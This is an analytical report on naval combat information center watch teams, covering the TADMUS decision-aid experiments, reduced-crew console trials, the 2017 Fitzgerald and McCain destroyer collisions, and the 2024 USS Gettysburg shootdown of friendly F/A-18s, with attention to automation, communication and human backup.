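TADMUS's last experiment tested the DSS and training together with complete six-person air-defense teams. The participants were 96 officers at the Surface Warfare Officers School, with an average of 9.6 years of service. Eight teams had the DSS and training, and eight control teams had neither (Johnston, Fiore and colleagues, 2002, *Application of Cognitive Load Theory*). In the DSS teams, only the CO and TAO had the system. The air-defense coordinator, tactical information coordinator, identification supervisor and electronic warfare supervisor kept the ordinary simulator screens.

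The training took five and a half hours, according to Johnston, Paris and Smith's 1999 plan for the experiment, *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*. Teams spent two and a half hours on a computer course in decision-making and half an hour on teamwork skills. They spent the rest running two practice scenarios and correcting their own mistakes in debriefs afterward. They replayed the scenario on the DSS during the debriefs, so the whole team learned what the CO and TAO could see. All sixteen teams then ran four 30-minute test scenarios.

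Raters who did not know which teams had received the training judged whether each team detected, identified and dealt with critical aircraft correctly and on time. Two raters agreed on 97 percent of these judgments on average, which makes the measurements more trustworthy than those in the earlier Alphatech experiment. Johnston and Fiore report that, in a separate analysis, the teams with the DSS and training made better decisions.

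The result supports the package but cannot show which part worked, because the experimental teams had an extra day, a new display and more structured debriefs. Five other teams had used the DSS without the training in 1998, but mainly so that the researchers could refine their procedures. The researchers tried to balance the officers' specialties between the two groups but could not assign officers at random.

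Johnston and Fiore's paper also proposes a measure that combines performance with workload. It adapts a score from research on teaching, usually written as

efficiency = (performance − workload) / √2

where both figures are in standard deviations from the average. A team that performs one standard deviation above average, with a workload half a standard deviation below, scores (1 + 0.5) / 1.41, or about 1.06. A team with average performance and a workload 1.5 standard deviations below average gets the same score. That is a poor way to choose an air-defense team, since a crew may feel relaxed because it has missed something. The best teams in Sperry's study reported a heavier workload than the worst.

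### Half the crew

The Navy had a financial reason to want smaller teams. Martin, Campbell and Cannon-Bowers, in *Measuring the Impact of Advanced Technology on Manning Combat Information Centers*, cite an estimate that removing 23 combat systems sailors from each of 32 planned DD 21 destroyers would save $1.3 billion over 35 years. That is about $50,000 per post per year. The Navy wanted to cut the whole crew of such a ship from 350 to 95. For air defense, the aim was to use half as many people as an Aegis team.

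Martin and colleagues did not expect automation alone to be enough. Computers take over routine work most easily, so they can leave people with too little to do in quiet periods and too much in a crisis. Someone also has to monitor the automation and work out what has gone wrong when it fails.

The new console, the Multimodal Watchstation, had several screens and let one operator do work that Aegis spread across several posts. One function automatically assigned an identity to each track, and the operator checked the assignment. A more advanced version added a task manager. For example, when an aircraft met the conditions for a radio query, the software added the task to a list and drafted the message. The operator reviewed the message and sent it, and the software could speak it over the radio in a synthetic voice.

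*Human-Centered Shipboard Systems and Operations* (Osga, 2003) compared eight nine-person Aegis crews with eight five-person crews using the new consoles. Six of the small crews had the basic version and two had the full software. In a realistic scenario, the crews identified aircraft, directed friendly fighters, issued warnings and defended the ship. The table gives the results for one aircraft that gradually showed signs of hostility and then attacked.

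| Crews | Noticed the important changes in its movement | Questioned or warned it | Engaged its missile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis, nine people | 1 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| New consoles, basic version | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| New consoles, full software | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

Most Aegis crews still shot at the missile, but only at the last moment. If the equipment made no difference, a split in the warnings as uneven as two of eight against eight of eight would occur less than 1 percent of the time. But this aircraft was one of a few examples Osga chose from 25 critical events, so the evidence from the whole scenario could be weaker.

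Across the scenario, the small crews reported new tracks more consistently than the large ones and missed fewer of them. The two crews with the full software missed only one report. Expert observers did not find the small crews overloaded compared with the large ones. However, the observers knew which equipment each crew was using, and the two sets of tests were about a year apart. Osga, who worked on the console, calculated that the Aegis crews' results varied so much that a proper statistical comparison would need more than 20 teams.

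The full software is harder to judge. Santoro and Kieras (2005), in *A Comparison of Air Defense Warfare Task Performance*, write that experienced crews testing it tended to fall back on their familiar chain of command, so the tests did not clearly show how much the task manager helped. They then simulated a team of four operators who always follow the procedure. The team handled 70 tracks over about an hour and a half, and generally performed better with the task manager. These results show what the software could do for people who use it exactly as its designers intended, but the tests with human crews showed that real sailors may not.

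### What a smaller team gives up

A smaller team passes reports through fewer people, so it loses less detail. But it may also have only one person looking at evidence that two people would have seen on an Aegis ship. On the Vincennes, the tactical information coordinator repeated the identification supervisor's transponder check and got a different reply. If one operator had done both jobs, there might have been no second check.

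Santoro and Kieras built this kind of help into their best-case model. A simulated operator who noticed a critical event announced it over the intercom, so a teammate who was busy reading a message could still hear about it. In their worst-case model, everyone worked alone, and an operator who failed to see an event had no other way to learn of it.

Software can replace some of this backup. As an invented example, suppose a watchstander has a 20 percent chance of missing an aircraft's descent. Two people who watch independently will both miss it 4 percent of the time. If the Navy replaces one of them with software that misses 10 percent of descents, the team's chance of missing one falls to 2 percent if the remaining person keeps watching independently, but rises to 10 percent if that person looks only when the software raises an alert. A smaller team can therefore be safer than a larger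 one, but only if its members keep looking for themselves.

More people do not guarantee an effective check either, since the second reading on the Vincennes did not change anyone's mind. When the Navy merges posts, it needs to find out which checks the old team actually made and assign each one to a person or computer that does not depend on the same source.

### Newer decision aids

The task manager and automatic identification followed rules that experts had written. In more recent research, software has a larger part in dividing the work. In *A Cognitive Efficiency Approach to Assessing Workload-Performance Tradeoffs in Human-Autonomy Teams*, 28 military personnel completed ten simulated combat missions, some with an autonomous aid and some without. The aid signaled when to switch tasks and let the team reassign work flexibly. Missions with the aid had higher "cognitive efficiency", a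 balance of performance and workload. This balance is like the one in the last TADMUS experiment, and the same caution about low workload applies.

| Aid | Work it takes over | Whose work | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSS | Remembering a track's history and which actions are due | CO and TAO, and operators who answer their questions | Prototype, tested with human teams |
| Automatic identification | Proposing an identity for each track | Identification supervisor, who would then check it | Prototype console, tested with eight small crews |
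| Task manager | Noticing that a query is due, then writing and speaking it | Air-defense coordinator and identification supervisor | Prototype, tested with two human crews and a simulation |
| Autonomous aid | Prompting people to switch tasks and helping share out work | Team members and their leader | Simulator experiment with 28 people |

None of these results comes from a system in service on a warship. The three naval prototypes are also more than twenty years old, so they are weak evidence about AI aids in 2025 and 2026, especially software that learns from data. Such software might recognize a threat that nobody wrote a rule for. But a list of evidence for and against its conclusion would help the crew only if the list reflected how the software reached that conclusion.

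Measuring how quickly an aid identifies aircraft tests the software but not the watch team. A useful trial would also give the aid some wrong data and count how often the crew caught the error before firing. The published results of the reduced-crew tests do not include such a count.

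## What did the 2017 destroyer collisions show about these watch teams?

In the summer of 2017, two Aegis destroyers collided with merchant ships while crossing busy water at night, a routine task for any warship. USS Fitzgerald hit the container ship ACX Crystal off Japan on 17 June, and seven of its sailors died. USS John S. McCain hit the tanker Alnic MC near Singapore on 21 August, and ten died. The Fitzgerald's combat information center (CIC) failed to warn the bridge about the Crystal. On the McCain, nearly all the mistakes investigators described happened on the bridge.

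The main public accounts are the US Navy's *USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain Collision Reports*, published in November 2017, and its *Comprehensive Review of Recent Surface Force Incidents* (2017), which looked for causes common to four accidents that year. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, also reported on both collisions. The Navy kept its full investigations under legal privilege because of possible lawsuits. It also redacted parts of the NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* (2019).

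### What the Fitzgerald's CIC owed the bridge

The NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer Fitzgerald and Philippine-Flag Container Ship ACX Crystal* (2020) describes the captain's standing orders, which required the CIC to track and report every ship that would pass within a set distance. For the closer ones, the CIC also had to work out course, speed and closest point of approach, the shortest distance that will separate two ships if neither turns or changes speed. The officer of the deck, on the bridge, had to make sure the CIC did this and have the bridge team calculate the same figures separately. The officer also had to call the captain if a ship would pass within three nautical miles.

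A sailor can find another ship's closest point of approach with a pencil and a plotting sheet, whose center represents the sailor's own ship. The sailor marks the other ship's bearing and distance, marks them again about three minutes later, and extends a line through the two marks. The shortest distance from the center to the line is the closest approach, and a line through the center means a collision. The answer becomes wrong as soon as either ship turns, so the sailor has to keep plotting.

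The NTSB counted 20 people in the CIC, seven of whom had duties connected with nearby ships. A surface warfare supervisor searched by radar, and another sailor searched with a night-vision camera. Both reported to a surface warfare coordinator, who combined their reports for the bridge. The tactical action officer (TAO) had to make sure the whole room supported the bridge.

### Twenty-two minutes off Japan

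At 1:08 a.m. the officer of the deck noticed two ships on the bridge radar, about 12 miles away and ahead to the right. Under international rules, a ship must keep clear of another crossing from its right and should avoid passing in front of it. The Fitzgerald had to keep clear of three ships, including the Crystal, but continued ahead.

The Fitzgerald was making about 20 knots and the Crystal 18.5, on courses roughly 121 degrees apart. They were therefore closing at

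√(20² + 18.5² − 2 × 20 × 18.5 × cos 121°)

or about 33.5 knots. At that speed, the 6.5 miles between them at 1:19 would take less than 12 minutes. The table combines the Navy and NTSB timelines, with the distance at 1:22 estimated from the closing speed.

| Time (a.m.) | Miles apart | On the bridge | In the CIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:08 | 12 | The officer of the deck sees two ships but cannot get the radar to track them | The surface warfare coordinator goes to the restroom at about this time |
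| 1:19 | 6.5 | The officer of the deck expects the Crystal to pass 1,500 yards away | The coordinator returns at about this time and sees no ships on his radar |
| 1:22 | 5 | The junior officer of the deck recommends slowing, but the officer of the deck disagrees | No warning to the bridge |
| 1:25 | 3 | The officer of the deck notices the Crystal closing quickly | No warning to the bridge |
| 1:30 | 0 | The ship speeds up and turns hard left, too late | The camera operator and TAO see the Crystal too late to act |

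According to the US Navy, the officer made her 1,500-yard estimate at 1:17. The Crystal was then partway through a planned turn, so even a correct calculation would soon have been out of date. The Navy could not establish which ship the officer was tracking. A CIC plotting the same ships could have caught either problem.

According to the Navy report, the Fitzgerald held a course of 190 degrees, but the NTSB found that it turned to 200 degrees at about 1:22, for reasons nobody explained. The NTSB account is better supported, because the ship's log and radar data from another merchant ship, the Wan Hai 266, both show the turn. Without the turn, the Fitzgerald would have avoided the collision by passing about 1,000 yards in front of the Crystal, still much closer than the captain's three-mile limit.

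### Working equipment that nobody consulted

The Fitzgerald had two surface-search radars. The CIC team mainly used the SPS-67, and the surface warfare supervisor's screen was badly cluttered. The bridge team mainly used the SPS-73, which also fed a navigation display with a screen in the CIC. That screen showed ships the CIC team should have been tracking, but neither the coordinator nor the supervisor looked at it or switched radars. The ship also received automatic identification system (AIS) broadcasts, in which merchant ships report their position, course and speed by radio.

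One radar display in the CIC was out of order, but the NTSB concluded that it did not contribute to the collision. Nobody asked a technician to look at the cluttered screen, so it is unclear whether a fault or poor tuning caused the clutter. The US Navy blamed both equipment and people, reporting that operators had come to accept radar faults as routine and did not tune the sets properly.

Several people from the CIC told investigators that no ship had come close enough to need plotting, but the recorded navigation screens show otherwise. The camera operator said he had seen at least 80 ships during the watch, but little of what he saw seems to have reached his teammates. Meanwhile, the Wan Hai 266 picked up the Fitzgerald at 7.3 miles and tracked it until the collision, even though the Navy had designed the destroyer to be hard to see on radar.

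### What neither room knew about the other

The Fitzgerald's executive officer did not trust the officer of the deck. He told investigators he was comfortable with the watch because the experienced surface warfare coordinator could back her up from the CIC. The coordinator described his involvement with the bridge as "somewhat limited". The executive officer had not told the captain about his doubts, and went to bed at about 11:30 p.m.

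The bridge team did not know that the CIC's main radar picture was poor, and the CIC team did not know that the officer of the deck was having trouble telling the ships apart. Either team could have found this out by asking, but the two teams hardly spoke to each other. Silence from the CIC team could mean there were no dangerous ships or that nobody was tracking them. An admiral's silence is ambiguous in the same way under command by negation. The TAO said the watch did not normally discuss the route or expected traffic beforehand, so the CIC team had no particular reason to expect a busy crossing.

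More reports would have helped the Fitzgerald's bridge, whereas the Vincennes team needed someone to check the reports it already had.

The Fitzgerald collision also suggests that a watch organized mainly for air defense can neglect a ship a few miles away. About two-thirds of the people in the CIC had other duties, and the TAO, who was responsible for both defending the ship and supporting the bridge, did not make the surface team do its tracking. But the surface team had enough people and equipment to find the Crystal, and the NTSB blamed poor communication, training and fatigue, without suggesting that air defense had distracted anyone. Neither collision involved a weapon, so they are poor evidence about how well crews supervise automatic fire.

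### Who was steering the McCain?

At 5:19 a.m. on 21 August, the McCain was approaching a crowded traffic lane at about 20 knots. Its captain saw the helmsman struggling to both steer and control the speed, and ordered a second sailor at the next console, the lee helm, to take over the throttles. While carrying out the order, the watchstanders unknowingly transferred the steering to the lee helm too, and the rudder centered. The helmsman had been holding a few degrees of right rudder against the current, so the ship began to swing left.

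The Alnic was only about 580 yards away when the helmsman reported that he had lost steering. The captain ordered the crew to slow the ship, but the throttles for the two propellers were no longer linked, and the lee helmsman slowed only the left one. The right propeller kept pushing for more than a minute, which turned the ship further left. Sailors at the emergency steering station in the stern then took control without checking the rudder setting, which was 33 degrees left. The crew regained proper control seconds before the collision.

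The steering had worked the whole time. The NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* reports that the crew was using a backup manual mode, which removed a safeguard against accidental transfers of control. The captain had ordered that mode 45 minutes earlier. According to NTSB findings reprinted by PassageMaker, the touch-screen controls made the mistakes more likely, and the written procedures did not explain how to transfer control. In a passage quoted by Riviera, the NTSB also noted that an operator can feel the position of a mechanical throttle but not a touch-screen one.

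This was a failure of supervisory control, although it did not involve Aegis. The Naval Safety Command's *Shipboard Steering Casualties* describes it as confusion about "who had control of what". The equipment operated as it was set, but the people watching it believed it had different settings. Aegis crews need to avoid a similar mistake about which engagement mode is active.

The McCain's CIC probably played a small part in its collision. The US Navy comprehensive review lists poor watchstanding on the bridge and in the CIC as a contributing cause, and criticizes both for not acting decisively once a collision was close. But it gives no example of a warning that the CIC failed to send. The Navy's collision report does not mention the CIC in its findings on the McCain, and the NTSB names only the bridge team in its statement of probable cause. A CIC plot made before the turn would also have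 helped little, because it would have been based on the McCain staying on course.

### Sleep, crew numbers and expired certifications

The Fitzgerald's crew spent the day before the collision loading ammunition, then practicing helicopter and small-boat operations until about 11 p.m. By 1:30 a.m., the officer of the deck had been up since 4 the previous morning, apart from a one-hour nap. The TAO reported getting no rest at all. The surface warfare coordinator had slept about three and a half hours before his watch. The camera operator kept falling asleep, and his supervisor made him stand up.

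The rotation made regular sleep difficult. Someone on watch from 2 a.m. to 7 a.m. one day was back on watch at 10 p.m. that night and at 5 p.m. the day after. The Fitzgerald was in Condition III, or wartime steaming, when the Navy's standard calls for giving sailors the chance to rest eight hours a day.

Fatigue probably reduced the watch's awareness and ability to respond, as the NTSB concluded, but it cannot explain everything. The officer in charge of the Crystal's bridge had rested for 12.5 of the previous 24 hours, yet he too failed to track the other ship on radar or turn in time.

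The McCain's executive officer and navigator had recommended calling the special team for entering port at 5 a.m., but the captain chose 6 a.m., partly to let his crew sleep. The team would have included more experienced people at the ship's controls. The Navy believes the collision probably would not have happened if he had called them early enough.

Crew shortages on the Fitzgerald were modest by the Navy's measures. "Fill" is the share of posts held by someone of the right rank and occupation, and "fit" is the share held by someone who also has the right training and experience. The ship had 93.6 percent fill against a target of 95, and 88.1 percent fit against a target of 92. The NTSB thought it "conceivable" that manning had weakened the watch. The figures support little more than that, because they cover the whole ship and do not show whether the CIC was short of people.

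Formal qualifications were a poor guide to skill. Everyone on the Fitzgerald's watch had qualified for their post. On the McCain, three people on the bridge watch were on loan from the cruiser USS Antietam, which had different steering controls. Two had qualification dates that matched the day they came aboard, and neither had requalified on the McCain's equipment.

Whole ships had also let their training certifications expire. The US Navy comprehensive review found that ships based in Yokosuka, Japan, had to write plans for managing the risk. Almost all of these plans gave a lack of training time as the reason and proposed rescheduling the training. The ships went to sea anyway, and no independent organization checked whether they met the standards.

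### Reforms after the collisions

In 2013 the Navy recommended watch schedules based on the body clock, but it did not make them mandatory until September 2017. On these schedules, a sailor stands watch at the same times every day and can sleep at regular hours. The NTSB considered these schedules incomplete because a sailor with fixed watches can still spend the rest of the day working. It wanted the Navy to adopt the rest rules for merchant ships, which require at least 10 hours of rest in any 24 hours and 77 hours in any week.

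The Navy instead set a standard of 87 off-duty hours a week, or about 12.4 a day. Sailors also need some of that time for meals and washing. A weekly total alone would not prevent another day like the Fitzgerald's, so captains must also check watch lengths and working days. The Navy planned to survey fatigue on each ship over a 36-month cycle. In April 2020, the NTSB accepted this as an alternative to its recommendation, provided the Navy carried it out properly.

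The comprehensive review recommended training the bridge and CIC teams together. Simulators on shore would include CIC functions, and instructors would assess both teams in the same scenarios, including emergencies. Such an exercise could have shown the Fitzgerald's officers how little the two teams communicated. The review also proposed a permanent headquarters to train and certify the ships based in Japan, and canceled the plans for managing expired certifications.

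In August 2019 the Navy announced that it would start replacing the touch-screen controls on its destroyers with mechanical ones the following summer, according to Professional Mariner. The Navy also told ships to broadcast their own AIS data in heavy traffic. The Fitzgerald's standing orders had already required this, but the ship was receiving AIS data without sending its own. The NTSB therefore asked the Navy to have ships broadcast near any commercial traffic unless secrecy mattered, so that captains would not have to decide what counted as heavy traffic.

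By August 2020 the Navy had told the NTSB that it had finished its first two groups of reforms, which included fatigue rules, better manning and workshops on bridge teamwork. The NTSB still recommended that the Navy revise its teamwork training to improve communication between the bridge and the CIC. Its report lists what the Navy had done but gives no figures on whether crews were sleeping more or CICs were reporting more nearby ships.

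## Why did USS Gettysburg fire on friendly aircraft in 2024?

Early on 22 December 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg fired missiles at two American F/A-18 Super Hornets that were returning to the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The cruiser's crew mistook the jets for cruise missiles. One Super Hornet went down after its two aviators ejected, and the other narrowly escaped. Several systems that should have identified the jets as friendly were unreliable, and the watch in the combat information center (CIC) did not know this. People with better information did not get it to the captain in time.

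The Navy released its 152-page investigation report in December 2025 with names, penalties and many conclusions blacked out. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* calls it the most heavily redacted of four reports on the Truman's deployment. Most of the public evidence comes from passages journalists have quoted and from officials who briefed them anonymously.

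### Combat in the Red Sea

The Houthis, an Iran-backed rebel movement in Yemen, attacked ships in and around the Red Sea after Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023. They tried to engage U.S. Navy forces more than 200 times, according to a chart in the investigation report described by Air Force Times. A Navy official said more than 30 American surface warships had taken part in the fighting, as reported in TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

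If each of those attempts counts as one chance to fire on friendly aircraft, the Gettysburg incident gives a rate of about one in 200, or 0.5 percent. With only one incident, the true rate is very uncertain, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.01 to 2.8 percent. The count is also a poor measure of how often crews had to judge a contact, because one attack could involve several missiles and drones, and crews also tracked friendly aircraft that they correctly left alone.

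An allied ship made a similar mistake earlier in the campaign. In February 2024, a German warship fired at an American MQ-9 Reaper, and only a technical fault in the ship's radar system kept the missiles from reaching the drone, according to Business Insider.

Fortune (2024) reported that Houthi attacks had at times left sailors only seconds to decide. The Truman's group faced ballistic missiles, anti-ship cruise missiles and one-way attack drones, which explode on their targets. These weapons fly differently, so a CIC team could not rule out an attack just because a contact did not fly like a cruise missile. Wills, an expert, told American Homefront Project (2025) that protecting ships there had become even harder than in the 1980s, when the Vincennes crew misidentified an airliner.

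Defending against a real missile could also go wrong when one part of a ship's crew did not tell another what it was doing. On 28 April 2025, the Truman sped up to 30 knots and turned to avoid a ballistic missile. Nobody warned the sailors in the hangar, who had just unchained a Super Hornet to move it. The jet's brakes failed, and it rolled into the sea with its tow tractor. Investigators named the brakes as the main cause, but according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*, they also found that a warning would probably have kept the jet tied down.

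### The night of the shootdown

Times in this account are in Zulu, the military name for Coordinated Universal Time, which is three hours behind local time in Yemen. The shooting happened late on 21 December Zulu time.

The Truman launched its strike group's first attack on Houthi targets in Yemen at about 5 p.m. The Link 16 data network was down from about 6 p.m. until just after 9. The Houthis struck back sooner than the Gettysburg's crew expected. The group shot down two cruise missiles and two drones, and had reports of more drones in the air, according to TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)*.

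To meet this attack, commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the group, a role the original plan had not given them. The Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, told investigators that the change surprised him, and he called his superiors to raise his concern.

Commanders later ordered the defending aircraft back to the carrier. During the return, the Gettysburg's CIC changed watch and its helicopter came in to land. The crew reduced SPY-1 radar coverage for the landing and did not restore it until shortly before the engagements. Some radio messages about the returning aircraft went unacknowledged. Observers on the cruiser believed every friendly aircraft had landed, so when two Super Hornets appeared on their displays as "unknown", they mistook the jets for enemy missiles.

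The Gettysburg fired two SM-2 missiles between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. The crew of the first jet, which had been refueling other aircraft, saw the launch and assumed the missile was meant for a drone. Then the missile turned toward them, and they ejected just before it hit. The second jet had refueled from the first shortly before. Its crew saw the explosion and then another launch, and the pilot lit the afterburners. The second missile's motor burned out, and it passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) gives the distance as 100 feet.

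The cruiser also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire at it. The military's first statement mentioned only the jet that was lost. The investigators treat the shots as the captain's decision, so they resulted from people misjudging a contact, not from Aegis firing on its own.

### How two fighters came to look like missiles

The Gettysburg had not taken part in planning the strikes, and members of its watch did not understand when the strikes would happen, how the jets would leave and return, or how the Houthis might respond. A team that knows when its own aircraft are due back can expect unidentified contacts near the carrier at that time. The carrier's air wing had prepared an air-defense briefing, but the air and missile defense commander had not fully approved it, and some units never received it. This was especially serious because the Gettysburg was the group's air-defense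 command, responsible for the picture that the briefing described.

Identification friend or foe (IFF) should have caught the mistake, but the Gettysburg's IFF equipment failed often. According to watchstanders, it showed stale replies, did not display encrypted Mode 5 replies, and produced tracks that spiraled. It also failed to match replies with tracks from the Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC), a network that combines radar measurements from several ships and aircraft.

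The Washington Times (2025) reports that the operators who took over while the aircraft were returning did not know that the identification friend or foe (IFF) system was malfunctioning. This caused most of the watch's misunderstanding, because a contact without a friendly reply looked to the operators like one that had failed to answer.

As an invented example, suppose that a working system misses 5 percent of replies from friendly jets, a faulty one misses half, and a cruise missile never replies. The table gives the chance that a silent contact is friendly.

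| What the team believes about the traffic | IFF is working | IFF is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| A friend and a missile are equally likely | 5% | 33% |
| A friend is nine times as likely, because jets are still returning | 31% | 82% |

The Gettysburg's watch wrongly thought IFF was working and did not expect more jets. A team with those beliefs would put the chance that a contact was friendly at 5 percent. With the right information on both points, it would put the chance at 82 percent for the same contact.

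Link 16 offered a separate way to identify the jets. Each aircraft on the network sends messages giving its own position and identity, which the Navy calls precise participant location and identification (PPLI). The three-hour outage ended more than two hours before the shots, so it does not explain the mistake by itself. But the cruiser's link had been performing poorly for weeks, and a finding quoted by TWZ lists a PPLI problem among the ship's deficiencies. The network may therefore have been running without delivering the jets' PPLI messages.

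The helicopter landing probably also made identification harder. Aegis assigns an identity to a track, so if the radar loses an aircraft and later finds it again, the system may start a new track with no identity. The jets were also flying toward the carrier, as a missile aimed at it would. An E-2D Hawkeye, a radar aircraft that watches the sky for the whole group, could have kept tracking the jets, but its radar was having trouble too.

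The Aviationist writes that no mechanical failures contributed to the incident, although it also describes the IFF and Hawkeye faults. Its claim is very hard to accept given the findings that other outlets quote directly and the money the Navy has since spent on repairs. But the faults did not make the shots unavoidable, because a watch team that knew about them could have looked for other evidence before firing.

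### Too little time together

The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group. Over the deployment to that point, the cruiser and the carrier had been apart for nearly 60 percent of their time at sea.

Published dates for the arrival of the Truman and the Gettysburg in the Red Sea differ slightly. Air Force Times reports that the Truman arrived ten days before the incident and the Gettysburg on 18 December, but it also puts their arrivals four days apart, which contradicts those dates. According to TWZ, the group had been there for seven days and the Gettysburg for three. On either account, the Gettysburg had only a few days to adjust before the group's first strikes on Yemen.

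The two ships had also trained together less than planned. Before the deployment, a shortage of refueling ships on the East Coast cut a ten-day group exercise to two days. A strike group official told investigators that the group had moved from one item on the list to the next, with no chance to find out what did not work and try something else.

More time together might have exposed several of the weaknesses before anyone fired. For example, the cruiser could have practiced tracking a large group of returning jets with IFF switched off, while the carrier's staff practiced stopping a mistaken engagement. The investigators' view that poor integration contributed is plausible, but the seven days the cruiser spent with its group are not enough to determine how much. The number of days doesn't measure skill, and other ships may have worked with their groups just as little without firing on friendly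 aircraft.

People outside the CIC knew about some of the technical problems. Early in the deployment, the Navy identified "significant degradation" in the system that lets the Gettysburg work with other units, according to Business Insider. The problems affected network management, identification and weapons coordination. Investigators found that the strike group had left the cruiser's IFF faults largely unaddressed and that people had not properly reported faults up the chain of command. Commanders may therefore have known that the ship had a history of problems without knowing what was broken that night.

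### Who knew that the jets were friendly?

Investigators concluded that watchstanders across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the incident. The best-known account of what individual operators knew, Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, was online by 28 February 2025, before the investigators' report. Kevin Eyer, a retired Navy captain who had commanded three Aegis cruisers, wrote it using unnamed sources who he said knew parts of the story.

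| Who | What they knew | Why it did not stop the shots | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several Gettysburg watchstanders | IFF often failed | The watch on duty did not know it was failing then | TWZ, quoting the report |
| The strike group's lawyer | A supposed missile had changed to a friendly "blue" track | The lawyer noticed at 11:25, as the shooting began | Air Force Times, from the report |
| A Gettysburg operator | One of the jets had sent a friendly Mode 5 reply | The radar lost the jet, and the crew later labeled it a missile | Station HYPO only |
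| A Gettysburg operator who studied radar signals | The jet's own radar identified it | The operator sent the report by pushing a button, and it stuck in the computer | Station HYPO only |
| Someone on the carrier | The jet was friendly | One call on a busy radio circuit did not get through | Station HYPO only |

The published findings support much of Eyer's general account. They confirm the reduced radar coverage, the missing Mode 5 replies, the PPLI problem and the lack of a timely order from the admiral's staff. They also support his point that people failed to speak up forcefully. The quoted passages neither confirm nor contradict his three claims about individual people.

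Eyer's explanation of the computer faults is more detailed than the Navy's. He wrote that the ship's command-and-decision software sometimes held up PPLI reports, reports of radar signals and Mode 5 replies, and that the Navy had delivered the software without telling the crew about these faults. A Navy official later confirmed that Aegis had software problems and said that the IFF problem also affected ships other than cruisers. The official's statements support Eyer on the general cause, but they do not show that all three kinds of message were held up that night.

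He also described a safeguard that would have depended on the same faulty equipment. He wrote that Aegis automatically queries a target's transponder before firing and will not let the ship shoot at an aircraft that gives a valid Mode 5 reply. If he is right, the safeguard works only when the reply reaches the computer, so Aegis would let the ship fire on a friendly aircraft whose reply was lost, just as it would on a missile.

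The investigators found the engagement preventable, while Eyer called it "inevitable" once the faults had combined. Eyer's own examples support the investigators, since either of the two Gettysburg operators could have warned the captain by voice.

### Why did nobody order the cruiser to stop?

The battle watch captain, who oversees the fighting for the admiral, could have stopped the Gettysburg under command by negation. This officer received the first report of an engagement at 11:25. Someone then called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us," and word spread that the cruiser might be firing on its own side. But for almost five minutes, the battle watch captain gave no order to hold fire, break off the engagement or cease fire.

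The second missile left within about a minute of the first, so only a very quick order could have prevented that launch. If the battle watch captain had needed 10 seconds to take in the report, 20 to decide and 10 to contact the cruiser, the order would have arrived after 40 seconds. An officer could have acted that fast only by doubting the target's identity almost at once. A slightly later order could still have helped, because an Aegis crew may be able to abort a missile in flight and because the third jet was still in danger.

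Investigators found that the admiral should have stepped in to stop the shot at the second jet, according to Task & Purpose. They said communication was ineffective and informal because the warfare commanders and the admiral's staff lacked cohesion and had trained together too little. People on different ships were confused about what the Gettysburg was shooting at. Calls to cease fire went unheard or were ignored, and public accounts do not identify who made them.

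The staff may at first have had the same wrong picture as the cruiser. The lawyer saw friendly tracks where the display had previously shown an enemy missile, which suggests that the false identity had reached the carrier too. In that case, the first report would have looked like the cruiser defending the group from another cruise missile, and the battle watch captain would have had no obvious reason to object.

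That could explain the first moments of silence, but not a silence of nearly five minutes. The radio call gave the staff a direct warning from outside the cruiser's CIC. They might have hesitated because a false warning could leave the carrier undefended during a real attack, or because they assumed the air-defense ship knew better, which is why the captain of USS Sides had deferred to the Vincennes in 1988. Both explanations are guesses, because there is no public evidence of what the battle watch captain was thinking.

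The Navy had a code word, "Bittersweet", for a possible friendly-fire incident. Saying it is quicker than explaining the situation, but someone has to recognize the situation first. According to Air Force Times, commanders recognized it too late to prevent the shootdown.

### What the investigators concluded

Rear Admiral Kavon Hakimzadeh, the commander of another carrier strike group, oversaw the investigation. It put most of the blame on the Gettysburg's captain, who had "low situational awareness", and found that his CIC team was "unable to help him regain it". The captain did not understand which aircraft were still flying or how little he could rely on his own systems. His team shared at least some of these mistaken beliefs, so asking them for confirmation might not have corrected him.

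Task & Purpose, Breaking Defense, The Washington Times and The Aviationist report the main finding that the decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent". TWZ prints "responsible" instead of "reasonable", which is probably a copying error.

The investigators judged the captain against all the information available to him, including what he could have found out. They noted that earlier decisions, some outside his control, had limited him, but found that he could have understood and reduced the problems with the ship's equipment and its watch team's skill. This is a stricter test than the one General Crist and Admiral Crowe applied after the Vincennes shootdown, when they asked mainly whether Captain Rogers had acted reasonably on what he knew. The different verdicts on the two captains therefore do not show that the Gettysburg's captain had better information when he fired.

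U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists three contributing causes: a shortage of joint training, a lack of cohesion across the group, and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser. If Eyer is right, the operator who had seen a Mode 5 reply could have provided that backup by saying aloud that the contact might be a returning jet and repeating it if the captain did not respond.

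Backup of this kind depends on people realizing that they know something others do not. An operator who assumes everyone can see the same friendly reply has no reason to mention it. An operator who has sent a report by computer may think the captain has received it. Crews can reduce this risk by requiring a spoken answer to any report that could stop a shot. Training people to be more assertive would not be enough if they did not know their messages were getting lost.

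The investigators also criticized the crew for relying too much on the ship's systems, citing an "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working. Part of the problem was that people who had not been told about a fault could hardly allow for it. But some watchstanders knew the equipment had a record of failing, and "multiple data points" suggested that the jets were friendly, so the crew had reasons to question what it saw.

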